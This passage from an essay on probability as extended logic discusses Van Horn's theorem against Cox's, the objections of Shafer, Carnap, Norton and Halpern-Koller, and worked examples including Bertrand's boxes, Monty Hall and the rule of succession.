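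More grades of "undecided" wouldn't help, because a robot with any fixed number of grades would fail on a long enough chain of one-way entailments. Suppose nine letters stand for the propositions that tomorrow's temperature will exceed 30 degrees, 29 degrees, and so on down to 22. Each proposition entails the next but not the reverse, so R4 requires nine different plausibilities. The premise that contains only these conditionals leaves ten truth assignments, and the formula gives the propositions probabilities of 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10.

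A theorem about every function that meets four requirements would be worthless if no function met them. To rule this out, Van Horn defines A | X directly as the ratio above and checks the requirements one at a time:

- R1 holds because equivalent formulas have the same satisfying assignments.
- R2 holds because each assignment that satisfies X can be extended to the defined letter in exactly one way, so both counts stay the same.
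- R3 holds because an unrelated formula Y multiplies both counts by the number of assignments that satisfy Y.
- R4 holds because, if B ranks above A, then the assignments for B include all those for A and at least one more.

### What changes from Cox's theorem

The table compares the two sets of assumptions, using Van Horn's summary of Cox's theorem as later writers have refined it.

| | Cox's theorem | Van Horn's theorem |
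|---|---|---|
| Plausibility values | Real numbers | Any values with at least a partial order |
| "Not" | A function S exists | No assumption |
| "And" | A continuous, strictly increasing function F exists | No assumption |
| Range of values | Dense | No assumption |
| Premise | In some versions, any state of information | A propositional formula |
| Result | The rules of probability | The rules and the value of every probability |

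The first row matters most for the debate over whether one number is enough. In a comment on *probability theory does not extend logic*, Van Horn pointed out that the single number now follows from the requirements. One can therefore no longer cite Keynes's walker, who couldn't rank rain against no rain, to object that the theorem assumes comparability. Someone who wants to allow incomparable plausibilities has to reject one of the four requirements or say that the walker's information can't be written as a formula.

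Writers still tend to rely on Cox's older theorem. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) cites Cox for the claim that probability is the only consistent extension of logic, and lists real-valued degrees of belief among the assumptions. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* is closer to Van Horn's approach. It starts from the algebra of propositional logic, requires agreement with ordinary truth values as a limiting case, and also arrives at rational probabilities. But unlike Van Horn's approach, it assigns numbers to statements from the beginning.

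Van Horn derives more than Cox because he requires the state of information X to be a formula. Cox's rules don't fix the probability of heads, since X might include something that favours one side. When X is a formula, the robot can inspect everything it contains. If nothing in X distinguishes heads from tails, R1 and R2 imply that the two are equally plausible. A critic of R1 and R2 therefore has to discuss whether it is reasonable to count truth assignments equally.

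The restriction also means the theorem applies only to finite problems or finite approximations of infinite ones. Every probability it yields is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational value such as 1/√2 can only appear as a limit.

### Which requirement a critic would deny

Van Horn argues that his requirements are harder to dispute than Cox's because each preserves something that classical logic already has. That gives someone who rejects classical logic no reason to accept them. An intuitionist, for example, would deny R1, which makes A and ¬¬A equally plausible. Van Horn does not try to cover intuitionistic logic, so Colyvan's objection to the wider claim stands.

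Shafer would have to deny R4. Suppose a reasoner who uses Shafer's theory knows only that exactly one of six outcomes will occur. This evidence doesn't prove "1", "1 or 2", or the negation of either, so all four degrees of belief are 0. When a formula is the only evidence, Shafer's pairs of numbers amount to the three verdicts, with 1 and 0 for "true", 0 and 1 for "false", and 0 and 0 for "undecided". The function satisfies R1, R2 and R3 but fails R4 for the same reason as before.

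Possibility theory behaves the same way on such a premise, since all six outcomes are fully possible. The corresponding axiom in *The Geometry of Knowing* is weaker than R4 and requires only that A be no more plausible than B if A implies B.

This position is less comfortable for Shafer than the one Cox's theorem leaves him in. He can no longer simply say that belief needs two numbers. He has to say that a person who knows nothing about a die should believe "1 or 2" no more than "1", although "1" implies "1 or 2" and the reverse does not hold. Someone offered a free choice between a ticket that pays on "1" and a ticket that pays the same amount on "1 or 2" should clearly choose the second. Shafer's reasoner can also choose it, by noticing that it never pays less, but this amounts to using the implication ordering in decisions while keeping it out of the degrees of belief.

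R4 also requires any truth assignment that satisfies X to have a probability greater than 0, because it ranks above a contradiction. Some Bayesians may dislike this. A reader of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, the post in which Van Horn announced the theorem, called it "a pretty strong assumption". The reply was that X contains all the information the reasoner has, so if X doesn't rule out a possibility, the reasoner has no basis for giving it probability 0. This is convincing for a finite problem in which X is everything the reasoner knows.

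The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a probability function that violates R3. In its simplest version, the probability that the next raven is black is 1/2 before anyone has seen a raven, and 9/10 after eight black ones. If each raven has its own letter, a report on the first eight shares no letters with a query about the ninth. R3 therefore makes the report irrelevant, and the probability that the ninth is black stays at 1/2.

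Van Horn answers that Carnap left the relevant background knowledge out of the premise. The objection seems strong because people do learn from observing ravens, but if the premise contains information that connects the ravens with one another, the query and the report are no longer unrelated, and R3 doesn't apply. R3 only prevents the plausibility function from adding such a connection on its own, which logical consequence doesn't do either.

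### Why these invariances and not others

The case for R2 and R3 is that adding a definition or an irrelevant fact to a premise has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. But other additions also have this property, and they can change probabilities. Suppose a robot knows nothing about clouds and gives them a probability of 1/2. It then learns that rain implies clouds, where rain is a new propositional letter. Nothing new follows about clouds alone, because they may still be present or absent, yet their probability rises to 2/3.

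Halpern and Koller studied the general form of this invariance in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. They considered procedures that draw conclusions about probabilities from constraints on them, and called a procedure robust if no addition of this kind changes its conclusions about the old vocabulary. They proved that a robust procedure yields hardly more than deduction. For instance, if the constraints entail only that a probability lies from 0 to 1, the procedure can add at most that it isn't exactly 0 or 1.

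So any useful plausibility function has to give up this invariance somewhere. That is a good answer to anyone who demands complete robustness from Van Horn's function, but it weakens his argument for R2 and R3. His function doesn't preserve robustness, which is a property of logical consequence, so the fact that classical logic has a property can't be a sufficient reason to require it of a plausibility function.

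A definition extends each remaining truth assignment in exactly one way, and an irrelevant fact extends them all in the same number of ways, so neither changes the fractions. "If it rains, there are clouds" does change them, because it allows two extensions of an assignment where there are clouds and only one where there aren't. This explanation already assumes that truth assignments are the right things to count, so it can't serve as an independent argument for the theorem.

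The choice of vocabulary matters for the same reason. In an example from Halpern and Koller, someone learns that half of all birds fly and applies the method of maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the information. If the basic letters are "bird" and "fly", the method gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", with the condition that every flying bird is a bird, it gives 2/3. The second result comes from the same three-case count as before, with flying birds in place of rain and birds in place of clouds.

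Van Horn's formula gives the same two answers, and R2 doesn't make them agree. A robot with the letters "bird" and "fly" can define "flying bird", but a robot with "bird" and "flying bird" can't define "fly", because its vocabulary doesn't distinguish a bat from a stone. The first robot therefore divides non-birds into two cases, those that fly and those that don't, while the second has only one case for them all.

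Halpern and Koller prove that any procedure that treats unrelated propositions as independent by default, as Van Horn's function does, must depend on vocabulary in this way. They conclude that the choice of language carries a good deal of information. Van Horn can accept this, since his robots have different premises. But anyone who writes down a premise then has to choose its letters carefully, as well as its content.

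### Information that is not a formula

A critic can accept all four requirements and still deny that a formula captures what a person knows. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (Billington, 2026) develops a logic, without numbers, for reasoning from facts and from statements that are usually true but may occasionally be false. "Birds usually fly" isn't a formula with a truth value under each truth assignment to "bird" and "fly", so Van Horn's theorem doesn't apply to it until someone translates it into formulas, perhaps with many additional propositional letters.

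Premises about probabilities raise the same difficulty. Suppose the only information about a coin is that its probability of landing heads is between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value closest to an even chance. The centre-of-mass method, which averages over all the permitted probabilities, gives 0.75. When the premise is an ordinary formula, however, the two methods agree with each other and with Van Horn, because both give equal probability to every truth assignment that satisfies the premise.

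Maximum entropy has its own uniqueness theorems for such cases, and one of their principles, like R3, concerns irrelevant information. *Measure Selection* (2013) objects that the centre-of-mass method fails principles of this kind, although nobody would call it irrational. So a sensible person can reject one of a uniqueness theorem's principles even if the theorem is correct. For formulas, at least, maximum entropy and the centre-of-mass method give the same result.

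The most general doubt came from a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, who had only skimmed Van Horn's paper. The commenter suggested that identifying states of information with formulas might be too restrictive, because one can consistently give basic propositions unequal probabilities or make them depend on one another. The commenter also wondered whether one could always remove the difference by choosing different basic propositions.

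For finite problems with rational probabilities, the same result can be derived from properties of classical logic alone. The earlier weather example assigned probabilities of 0.2 to rain with clouds, 0.3 to clouds only and 0.5 to neither. Counting gives the same numbers if the premise has ten finer cases, two with rain and clouds, three with clouds only and five with neither. Such a premise exists, but a forecaster who considers rain 20% likely may not know of any ten cases that it could describe.

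Van Horn leaves this question open. He asks whether background information might include "soft" relationships, which are mere tendencies for propositions to go together. He gives suggestive examples of how to express them but doesn't claim that this is always possible. His theorem determines what a reasoner should conclude once the premise contains all the relevant information.

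## What has to be stated in the premise?

A plausibility function takes only a query and a premise, so background assumptions have no effect on the answer unless they are stated in the premise. These include trivial facts, such as that a die can't show two faces at once. Other assumptions are easy to miss, such as why an informant revealed one fact and not another, and leaving them out can change the answer a great deal.

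### No plausibility without a premise

Even in deduction, what follows from A depends on everything else the reasoner accepts. Jaynes makes this point in section 1.5 with the false statement "Beethoven outlived Berlioz". The statement isn't self-contradictory, since Beethoven did outlive many people of Berlioz's age. Refuting it takes further information, such as the fact that Beethoven died in 1827 and Berlioz in 1869. In a footnote to section 2.6, Jaynes complains that textbooks of Aristotelian logic never mention such background information.

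Plausibility depends on background information in the same way, which is why the notation A | X always has a place for it. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft of the book's fourth chapter, Jaynes says that the robot has no "absolute" probabilities. Before it receives any data about its current problem, its premise contains everything it has experienced since leaving the factory. He remarks that people who threw away what they knew yesterday could never know more than they can learn in one day.

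Jaynes calls this background "prior information", but it doesn't have to come before the data in time. He describes a scientist who has collected a mass of data and then, before analysing it, hears surprising news that changes how the analysis should go. The news counts as prior information although it arrived after the data. The division between prior information and data is a matter of convenience, because the final probability depends only on the two together.

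Whether two propositions are independent also depends on the premise. The apple crop has no influence on the peach crop, but someone who knows that both depend on the weather will expect fewer peaches after hearing that the apples have failed. For someone who doesn't know this, the news about apples may be irrelevant.

### How new premises change an answer

A deduced conclusion still follows when anything is added to the premise, because every truth assignment that satisfies the longer premise also satisfies the shorter one. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Probabilities of 1 and 0 also stay the same, as long as the new information is compatible with the old. Probabilities in between can rise or fall, as they did when the masked man produced his papers, and can do so repeatedly. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and the robot has to judge whether the outcome is at most 3.

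| What the robot has learned | Outcomes left | Probability of "at most 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1/2 |
| The outcome is odd | 1, 3, 5 | 2/3 |
| It is also greater than 2 | 3, 5 | 1/2 |
| It is also not 3 | 5 | 0 |

In his 1990 paper, Jaynes describes an experiment with ten trials in which the probability of eight or more successes is 0.46. If the first six trials produce only three successes, that probability drops to 0 in a single step, because the total can't exceed seven.

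Leaving something out of a probability calculation is therefore riskier than leaving it out of a deduction. If someone's knowledge is consistent, they can rely on a conclusion deduced from only part of it. But a probability calculated from only part of it may be too high or too low, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

### Meaning as a set of axioms

Jaynes compares the robot to a small child because it takes every statement literally. It has no information about what the letters stand for. If s₁ to s₆ represent a die showing 1 to 6, the robot treats them as unrelated propositions until the premise relates them. Van Horn relates them with a formula that combines two conditions, that at least one of the six is true and that no two are true together, so that exactly one is true.

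Counting truth assignments, as in Van Horn's theorem, shows that both parts are necessary.

| What the premise says | Truth assignments left | Probability of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the six letters | 64 | 1/2 |
| At least one is true | 63 | 32/63 |
| No two are true together | 7 | 1/7 |
| Exactly one is true | 6 | 1/6 |

In the third row the robot allows for a die that shows no face at all.

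The axioms also have to fit the vocabulary. Van Horn points out that a quantity with several possible values can be described with letters for either "it equals this value" or "it is at most this value". The two vocabularies can express the same propositions, so they should lead to the same probabilities, but they need different axioms. For the die, five letters for "at most 1" up to "at most 5" are enough, but the premise must add that "at most 1" implies "at most 2", and so on. With these four conditionals there are again six truth assignments, and "the outcome is 3", written as "at most 3 and not at most 2", is true in one of them. Without the conditionals there are 32 assignments, and the same proposition gets a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/6.

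Relations need axioms as well. Van Horn's example is a relation that means "x comes before y" in some ordering, which requires three statements:

- Nothing comes before itself.
- Of any two different things, at least one comes before the other.
- If x comes before y and y comes before z, then x comes before z.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara run a race without ties. There are nine propositions of the form "x finished before y", including "Anna finished before Anna", and so 512 truth assignments. The three axioms leave six, one for each possible order of finishing. If the robot learns that Anna beat Ben and Ben beat Clara, it can deduce that Anna beat Clara. Without any axioms, it would give this a probability of 1/2. With only the first two, the probability would be 2/3, because those axioms allow Anna and Clara to each finish before the other.

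The axioms also affect uncertain conclusions. If the robot learns only that Anna beat Ben, three orders are left, and Anna beat Clara in two of them. The probability that she beat Clara rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because Anna cannot have come last. A robot without the axioms would keep it at 1/2.

Carnap instead built such meanings into the language and reserved the second argument of his function for observed evidence.

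### Bertrand's boxes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised a puzzle in which the missing information looks irrelevant. Three boxes stand in a row, each with two drawers, and every drawer holds one coin. One box has two gold coins, one has two silver coins, and one has one of each. You don't know which box is which. You open the first drawer of the second box, and the coin in it is gold. How probable is it that the coin in that box's other drawer is gold too?

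Van Horn lists every arrangement of all three boxes that fits the evidence. The obvious approach, by contrast, is to consider only the second box. It can't be the box with two silver coins, so it is either the gold box or the mixed box, and the probability seems to be 1/2.

| First box | Second box | Third box | Other coin in the second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold, gold | gold, silver | silver, silver | silver |
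| silver, silver | gold, silver | gold, gold | silver |
| gold, silver | gold, gold | silver, silver | gold |
| silver, gold | gold, gold | silver, silver | gold |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | gold, silver | gold |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | silver, gold | gold |

The other coin is gold in four of the six cases, so the probability is 2/3. The difference comes from the mixed box, which can have its gold coin in either drawer. If the mixed box is the second one, the evidence shows that its gold coin is in the first drawer. If it is one of the other two, both possibilities remain, which doubles the number of cases in which the second box is the gold one. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, because the gold box was certain to show gold in its first drawer and the mixed box had only an even chance.

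The answer 1/2 would be right if the premise were only that each drawer of the second box held either gold or silver, with no information about the row of boxes. Seeing the gold coin would then leave two cases, one with gold in the other drawer and one with silver. Van Horn concludes that a reasoner may treat cases as equally probable only if the reasoner has no further information that would split some of the cases into more parts than others.

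### Monty Hall and the host's rule

In the Monty Hall problem, the missing information is how the evidence came about. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host opens door 3, shows you a goat, and offers to let you switch to door 2. Whether switching improves your chances depends on how the host chose which door to open.

Suppose the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat behind a door you didn't pick. If the car is behind door 1, he tosses a coin and opens door 2 on heads or door 3 on tails. Another host doesn't know where the car is and always lets the coin decide between doors 2 and 3. The position of the car and the result of the toss give six equally probable cases.

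| Car behind | Coin | Knowing host opens | Ignorant host opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| door 1 | heads | door 2, goat | door 2, goat |
| door 1 | tails | door 3, goat | door 3, goat |
| door 2 | heads | door 3, goat | door 2, car |
| door 2 | tails | door 3, goat | door 3, goat |
| door 3 | heads | door 2, goat | door 2, goat |
| door 3 | tails | door 2, goat | door 3, car |

You have seen a goat behind door 3. With the knowing host this happens in three cases, and the car is behind door 2 in two of them, so switching wins with probability 2/3. With the ignorant host it happens in only two cases, and switching wins in one of them, so the probability is 1/2, although you have seen the same thing. The probabilities differ because the ignorant host reveals the car in half of the cases in which switching would have won.

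So the premise has to include both the fact that the host opened door 3 and the rule the host used to choose it. Adding only "there is a goat behind door 3" leaves two possible positions for the car and gives each a probability of 1/2, whichever host you are facing.

The rule for the knowing host isn't enough either if the premise leaves out the coin. There are then four cases, because the host can open door 2 or door 3 if the car is behind door 1 but has no choice if it is elsewhere. Two of them fit the evidence, so counting gives 1/2 again. The problem arises before the host opens a door, because two of the four cases put the car behind door 1. Merely learning the rules of the game would therefore raise the probability that your first guess was right from 1/3 to 1/2. Including the coin prevents this by giving each position of the car the same number of cases.

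A real host might not toss a coin to choose a door. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, switching wins with probability 1/2. If he opens it only when he has to, switching is certain to win. A contestant who knows nothing about his habits can let heads and tails stand for an unknown preference for door 2 or door 3, and again gets a probability of 2/3 for winning by switching.

### All the evidence, and the same answer for everyone

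Desideratum IIIb requires the robot to use all its relevant evidence. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, Jaynes treats this as a matter of honesty. Someone who uses only part of the evidence is either ignoring information they have or presuming information they don't have. Including irrelevant information does no harm, because it cancels out in the calculation.

People often can't meet this standard, and Jaynes accepts that they have to approximate. In *Elementary Sampling Theory*, a draft of the third chapter, he discusses drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. A red ball just put back probably lies near the top, which makes red slightly more probable on the next draw. Statisticians usually shake the urn, call the draws "random" and ignore the effect. Jaynes calls this randomization "deliberately throwing away relevant information" that has become too complicated to handle. He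 objects only to the belief that shaking makes the simplified equations exact. Suppose half the balls are red, and that putting back a ball of either colour raises the probability of drawing that colour next by 0.01. He estimates that the simplified formula is then reasonably good for fewer than 100 draws. In longer series it can badly underestimate the probability of long runs of one colour.

If the robot uses everything in its premise and nothing else, its personality can't affect the result. In section 2.6, Jaynes uses this to explain the senses in which probabilities are "subjective" and "objective". They are subjective because they describe a state of knowledge, which no physical experiment could measure. Jaynes says this knowledge is the robot's, or that of anyone else who has the same information and reasons by the same desiderata. Probabilities are objective because everyone who meets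 these conditions should arrive at the same value, whatever they hope or fear.

People with different premises may correctly assign different probabilities. One viewer of the game show may say 2/3 and another 1/2, and both may be right if they have made different assumptions about the host. They can locate their disagreement by comparing premises. If their premises are the same and they still disagree, at least one of them has violated a desideratum.

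### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Comparing premises is possible only if people can state them. Van Horn's open question about "soft" relationships, or mere tendencies, therefore matters here too.

Suppose a farmer knows that dark clouds in the west usually bring rain. As a strict conditional this is false, because a single dry day would refute it. We could instead express the tendency with hidden states, a method Van Horn uses elsewhere in the paper. In the premise, the weather would be in exactly one of ten states, and it would rain in k of them. If "usually" means that k is 6, 7, 8 or 9, counting gives a probability of rain of 30/40, or 0.75. If it means 7, 8 or 9, the probability is 0.8. The farmer has never thought about the cutoff for "usually", so either formula adds information the farmer doesn't have.

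In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, section 4.4 of his book, Jaynes wants the robot to consider that a machine may have broken down so badly that 99% of its products are defective. He gives this a prior probability of about one in a million. He could write out a verbal premise that implies the number, but he takes a shortcut and supplies only the number, which he says is enough for the robot's purposes. Most people use probability this way in practice, and it would let the farmer just report 0.75. But the number then replaces the information it was supposed to come from. Two farmers with the same experience could report 0.75 and 0.8, and neither could show that the other had reasoned badly.

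Skilled judgement is a harder case than a vague tendency. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say which signs led her to think so. Jaynes observes in section 1.1 that people use their prior information unconsciously and almost instantly, and hide how complicated this is by calling it common sense. He also liked John von Neumann's reply in 1948 to someone who doubted that machines could think. Von Neumann said that if he were told precisely what a machine can't do, he could make a machine that does it. The nurse can't give such a precise description of what she does.

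Another person can still use her judgement, because "the nurse is worried" is an ordinary proposition. Suppose 5% of patients on the ward get worse, and the nurse worries about 80% of the patients who get worse and 10% of those who don't. By Bayes' theorem, her worry raises the probability that a patient will get worse from 0.05 to about 0.3. This calculation requires a record of her past judgements. It also requires some care if the robot has the patient's chart, since she may have been reacting to the same readings.

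However, the method doesn't help the nurse write down her own premise. She can treat her worry as one more piece of evidence, but what she knows about this particular patient remains unstated. Jaynes could answer that this is a limit of introspection, not logic, since whatever her brain responds to must be a fact about the patient that a proposition could describe. Even if he is right, no one can at present check whether a colleague has the same information as she does, and Jaynes's claim to objectivity depends on that comparison.

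## Where do the starting numbers come from, and do they allow learning?

Two people with the same premise should assign the same probabilities, but the product and sum rules don't supply the probabilities to start from. In his preface, Jaynes estimates that the principles for finding these from incomplete information make up "fully half" of the probability theory that current applications need. He found no such principles in Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms, which most textbooks follow.

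### The argument from relabelling

In section 2.4, Jaynes starts from a premise X, which implies that exactly one of the propositions A₁ to Aₙ is true. He compares the robot's problem with a second one that is identical except that A₁ is relabeled A₂′ and A₂ is relabeled A₁′.

1. A₁ and A₂′ are two names for the same proposition, and X has not changed. So A₁ is as probable in the first problem as A₂′ is in the second. This holds whatever X contains, even if X makes A₁ far more plausible than A₂.
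2. Now let X contain nothing about A₁ that it doesn't also contain about A₂. The robot then knows exactly the same in both problems, labels included. Desideratum IIIc, which demands equivalent plausibilities for equivalent states of knowledge, makes A₂ as probable in the first problem as A₂′ is in the second.
3. A₁ and A₂ therefore both have the probability of A₂′, so they are equally probable.

If exactly one of n propositions is true and the background information X gives no reason to favor any of them, swapping the labels of any two leaves Jaynes's robot with the same information. The robot would therefore contradict itself if it gave them different probabilities. Since the n equal probabilities add up to 1, each is 1/n. Jaynes follows Keynes in calling this the principle of indifference.

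Jaynes asks readers to suppress their intuition while following these steps. Intuition gives 1/n much faster, but it doesn't show that the result's validity depends on the condition in step 2.

Jaynes's example is an urn with ten balls of identical size and weight, numbered 1 to 10. Balls 4, 6 and 7 are black and the others are white. Someone shakes the urn and draws a ball blindfolded. Each ball has probability 1/10 of being drawn, and the three ways of drawing a black one exclude each other, so the probability of black is 3/10. With M black balls out of N, it would be M/N. Jaynes derives this ratio, which James Bernoulli made the definition of probability in 1713 and most writers used as the definition for the next 150 years.

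The premise distinguishes ball 4, which is black, from ball 5, which is white. But "black" is only an abbreviation for "ball 4, 6 or 7", and adding an abbreviation to a premise doesn't change what it supports. If the black paint were sticky, colour would affect the draw, and the premise would have to include that fact.

Van Horn derives a more general version from his requirements R1 and R2. If swapping two letters throughout the premise gives an equivalent premise, the propositions they stand for are equally plausible, whether or not they exclude each other. For instance, given the premise A ∨ B, A and B each have probability 2/3.

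### Two lists for one ball

The oldest objection to the principle of indifference is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are described. If the possible colours of a ball are listed as "red" and "not red", red gets 1/2, but if they are listed as "red", "blue" and "green", it gets 1/3. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) retells a version from Keynes about a man whose country is unknown. France gets 1/3 on the list "France, Ireland, Great Britain" and 1/2 on the list "France, British Isles".

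The two lists are different premises, so no single premise gives red both values. Van Horn gave the same reply to Shafer's example of life around Sirius. Swapping red and not-red leaves a premise with the single letter "red" unchanged. It changes a premise with three colours, because "not red" now covers two cases, so step 2 of the relabelling argument fails for that pair. The three-colour premise also rules out yellow balls.

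This means the robot is not inconsistent, but a person still has to choose a premise, and the choice can be hard to notice. For example, a robot might start from "France or the British Isles" and have one further letter, c. It defines Great Britain as "British Isles and c" and Ireland as "British Isles and not c". This premise allows the same three countries as the longer list, yet France keeps its 1/2, because c also splits the French case in two. The premises differ in how finely they divide the French case, which few people have a view about.

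Norton finds it far-fetched that one description could have a property that entitles us to apply indifference to it alone. Even if one did, he adds, someone ignorant enough wouldn't know of it. He supports this with a case in which the competing descriptions are mirror images. A glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. If we divide this range into three equal parts, from 1/2 to 1, from 1 to 3/2 and from 3/2 to 2, indifference gives each part a probability of 1/3. The probability that there is more wine than water is then 1/3 if the parts refer to the ratio of water to wine, but 2/3 if they refer to the ratio of wine to water.

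Swapping the words "wine" and "water" doesn't change the information, so "more wine" and "more water" must each have probability 1/2, and both of the equal divisions were wrong. But Norton shows that arbitrarily many distributions satisfy this symmetry. The most familiar has a density proportional to 1/x, where x is the ratio. The range and the symmetry are therefore not enough to determine the probability that the ratio exceeds 3/2.

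Norton keeps the principle of indifference and gives up the assumption that ignorance is a probability distribution. He holds that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every proposition that could be true or false. This removes the paradox, but it gives "Ireland" the same degree of belief as "the British Isles", although the first entails the second and not the reverse. Norton would therefore have to reject Van Horn's requirement R4, as Shafer would. He would also have to reject the conclusion of Wilcox's *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* (2019), which uses a thought experiment to argue that confidence in any particular outcome should fall as the list of possible outcomes grows. Most people would be less confident that a given suspect is guilty if there were a thousand suspects than if there were three.

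Norton and Jaynes disagree less than this suggests. Norton accepts equal probabilities when someone knows enough to identify the right list of possibilities. Jaynes's robot always has a list, because it can't reason without a premise. The robot is therefore never completely ignorant in Norton's sense, and they disagree about whether a person ever is.

### Why a conditional makes rain less probable

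Counting cases also lowers the probability of rain (A) when the robot learns that rain implies clouds (A → B). With no information, the robot gives rain a probability of 1/2, and after learning the rule, 1/3. This looks wrong at first, because a general rule about clouds hardly seems to be evidence for a dry day.

The drop follows from Bayes' theorem. Two of the robot's original four cases had rain, and the conditional holds in one of those and in both dry cases. The new probability of rain is therefore (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3. Taken literally, A → B rules out only the case where it rains and B is false, which accounted for half the prior probability of rain.

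People who expect the probability of rain to stay at 1/2 probably have some idea of why the rule holds that they haven't included in the premise. The table compares three premises that all entail A → B, where c is some further condition.

| Premise | Cases | Probability of rain | Probability of clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B ↔ A ∨ c: there are clouds if it rains or if c holds | 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
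| A ↔ B ∧ c: it rains if there are clouds and c holds | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the premise only defines "clouds" in terms of rain and c, so by R2 it can't affect the probability of rain. In the third row, the premise defines "rain", and the probability of clouds stays at 1/2. A forecaster would probably choose something like the third premise.

### Carnap's objection

Carnap considered giving every truth assignment the same weight, a function he called c†. He rejected it because, as in the earlier example, the probability that the next raven is black would stay at 1/2 however many black ravens had been seen. Van Horn quotes his objection that to adopt c† would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

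Carnap's alternative, c*, gives each possible number of black ravens the same weight and divides that weight equally among the assignments that produce that number. The table shows the weights for three ravens, with one letter for each raven.

| Black ravens | Truth assignments | Weight of each under c† | Weight of each under c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
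| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two black ravens, the assignment with a black third raven has weight 1/4 and the one with a non-black third raven has weight 1/12. The probability that the third is black is therefore 3/4. Learning is possible because c* gives more weight to uniform groups of ravens from the start.

Carnap never claimed that c* was the only adequate function, and he later replaced it with a family of functions, one for each positive number λ. For a property that an individual either has or lacks, if m of the first n individuals had it, the probability that the next one has it is (m + λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives c*, so after eight black ravens the probability that the next is black is 9/10. If λ is 20, that probability is about 0.64, and as λ grows without limit it approaches 1/2, the value c† gives.

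Carnap's logic does not fix λ, and Jaynes explains why in section 9.4. As Van Horn quotes him, "different inductive rules correspond to different prior information", and there is no general rule of induction. A biologist who knows that plumage varies little within a species should learn quickly from a few ravens, while someone who tosses a coin known to be fair should learn nothing from the results.

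On this view c† is the right function for a premise that doesn't connect the individuals. The robot sees only letters, which could stand for unrelated claims, such as claims about Beethoven's birthplace and the boiling point of lead. If eight of nine such claims proved true, nobody would expect the ninth to be true on that account. Jaynes describes a robot like this in chapter 9 of his book. The LessWrong post *The zen of maxent as a generalization of Bayes updates* describes how this "poorly informed robot" gives all sequences of N results the same probability and stays at 1/2 whatever it observes.

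According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap and Jaynes shared a concern with initial probabilities on which evidence has an objective effect. They disagreed about where the connection between ravens belongs. Carnap built it into the probability function, which then applies it to any individuals that share a predicate. Jaynes wanted it in the premise, where others can inspect it and object.

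### Writing the connection into the premise

Jaynes's answer depends on being able to express such a connection as a formula. Van Horn shows how to do this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the premise links to what can be observed. For ravens, it is a shared tendency to be black.

In the smallest useful version, three letters h₀, h₁ and h₂ stand for a tendency of 0, 1/2 and 1, and exactly one of them is true. Each raven is also in exactly one of two hidden states. The premise then says which ravens are black:

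- Under h₀, a raven in either state isn't black.
- Under h₁, a raven is black in state 1 but not in state 2.
- Under h₂, a raven in either state is black.

With two ravens there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases, all with the same weight.

| Tendency | Cases | First raven black | Both ravens black |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ (0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ (1/2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ (1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

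Before any observation, each raven is black with probability 6/12, or 1/2. Once the robot sees that the first raven is black, six cases remain. The second is black in five of them, so its probability of being black rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

The robot learns about the second raven from the first by updating its probabilities for the tendency. Seeing a black raven rules out h₀, leaves h₁ at 1/3 (two of the six remaining cases) and raises h₂ from 1/3 to 2/3. The second raven is then black with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

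The same table shows how unequal probabilities can come from equal weights. If we ignore the hidden letters and count only by colour, both ravens are black in five of the twelve cases, neither is in five, only the first is in one, and only the second is in one. These four combinations therefore have probabilities of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, whereas c† would have given each 1/4. Statisticians use the term marginalisation for adding up over unobserved quantities in this way.

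For a finer scale, Van Horn lets the tendency take the values 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, and gives each raven K hidden states. If the tendency is k/K, a raven is black in k of its K states. Every value of the tendency comes with the same number of cases, so each has probability 1/(K+1). The preprint of Van Horn's paper prints this as 1/(k+1), which must be a misprint, because for K = 2 the three probabilities would be 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to more than 1.

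The first raven is black with probability 1/2 for every K. Adding up the squares of the possible tendencies gives (2K+1)/(6K) for two black ravens. Dividing this by 1/2 gives the probability that the second is black if the first is:

P(second black | first black ∧ X) = (2K+1)/(3K)

The result is 1 for K = 1, because the premise then allows only tendencies of 0 and 1, so seeing one raven is enough to know the colour of them all. It is 5/6 for K = 2 and 0.7 for K = 10, and it approaches 2/3 as K grows.

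### The rule of succession

The limit of 2/3 is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) states in *The Rule of Succession* that if an event has occurred m times in succession, the probability that it will occur again is (m+1)/(m+2). One success gives 2/3 and eight give 9/10, the same values as c*. Laplace assumed that every value of an unknown proportion between 0 and 1 was equally probable, and Van Horn's premise approximates this assumption when K is large. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) gives the probability of a first failure after n successes as 1/(n+2), which shrinks steadily as n grows but never reaches 0.

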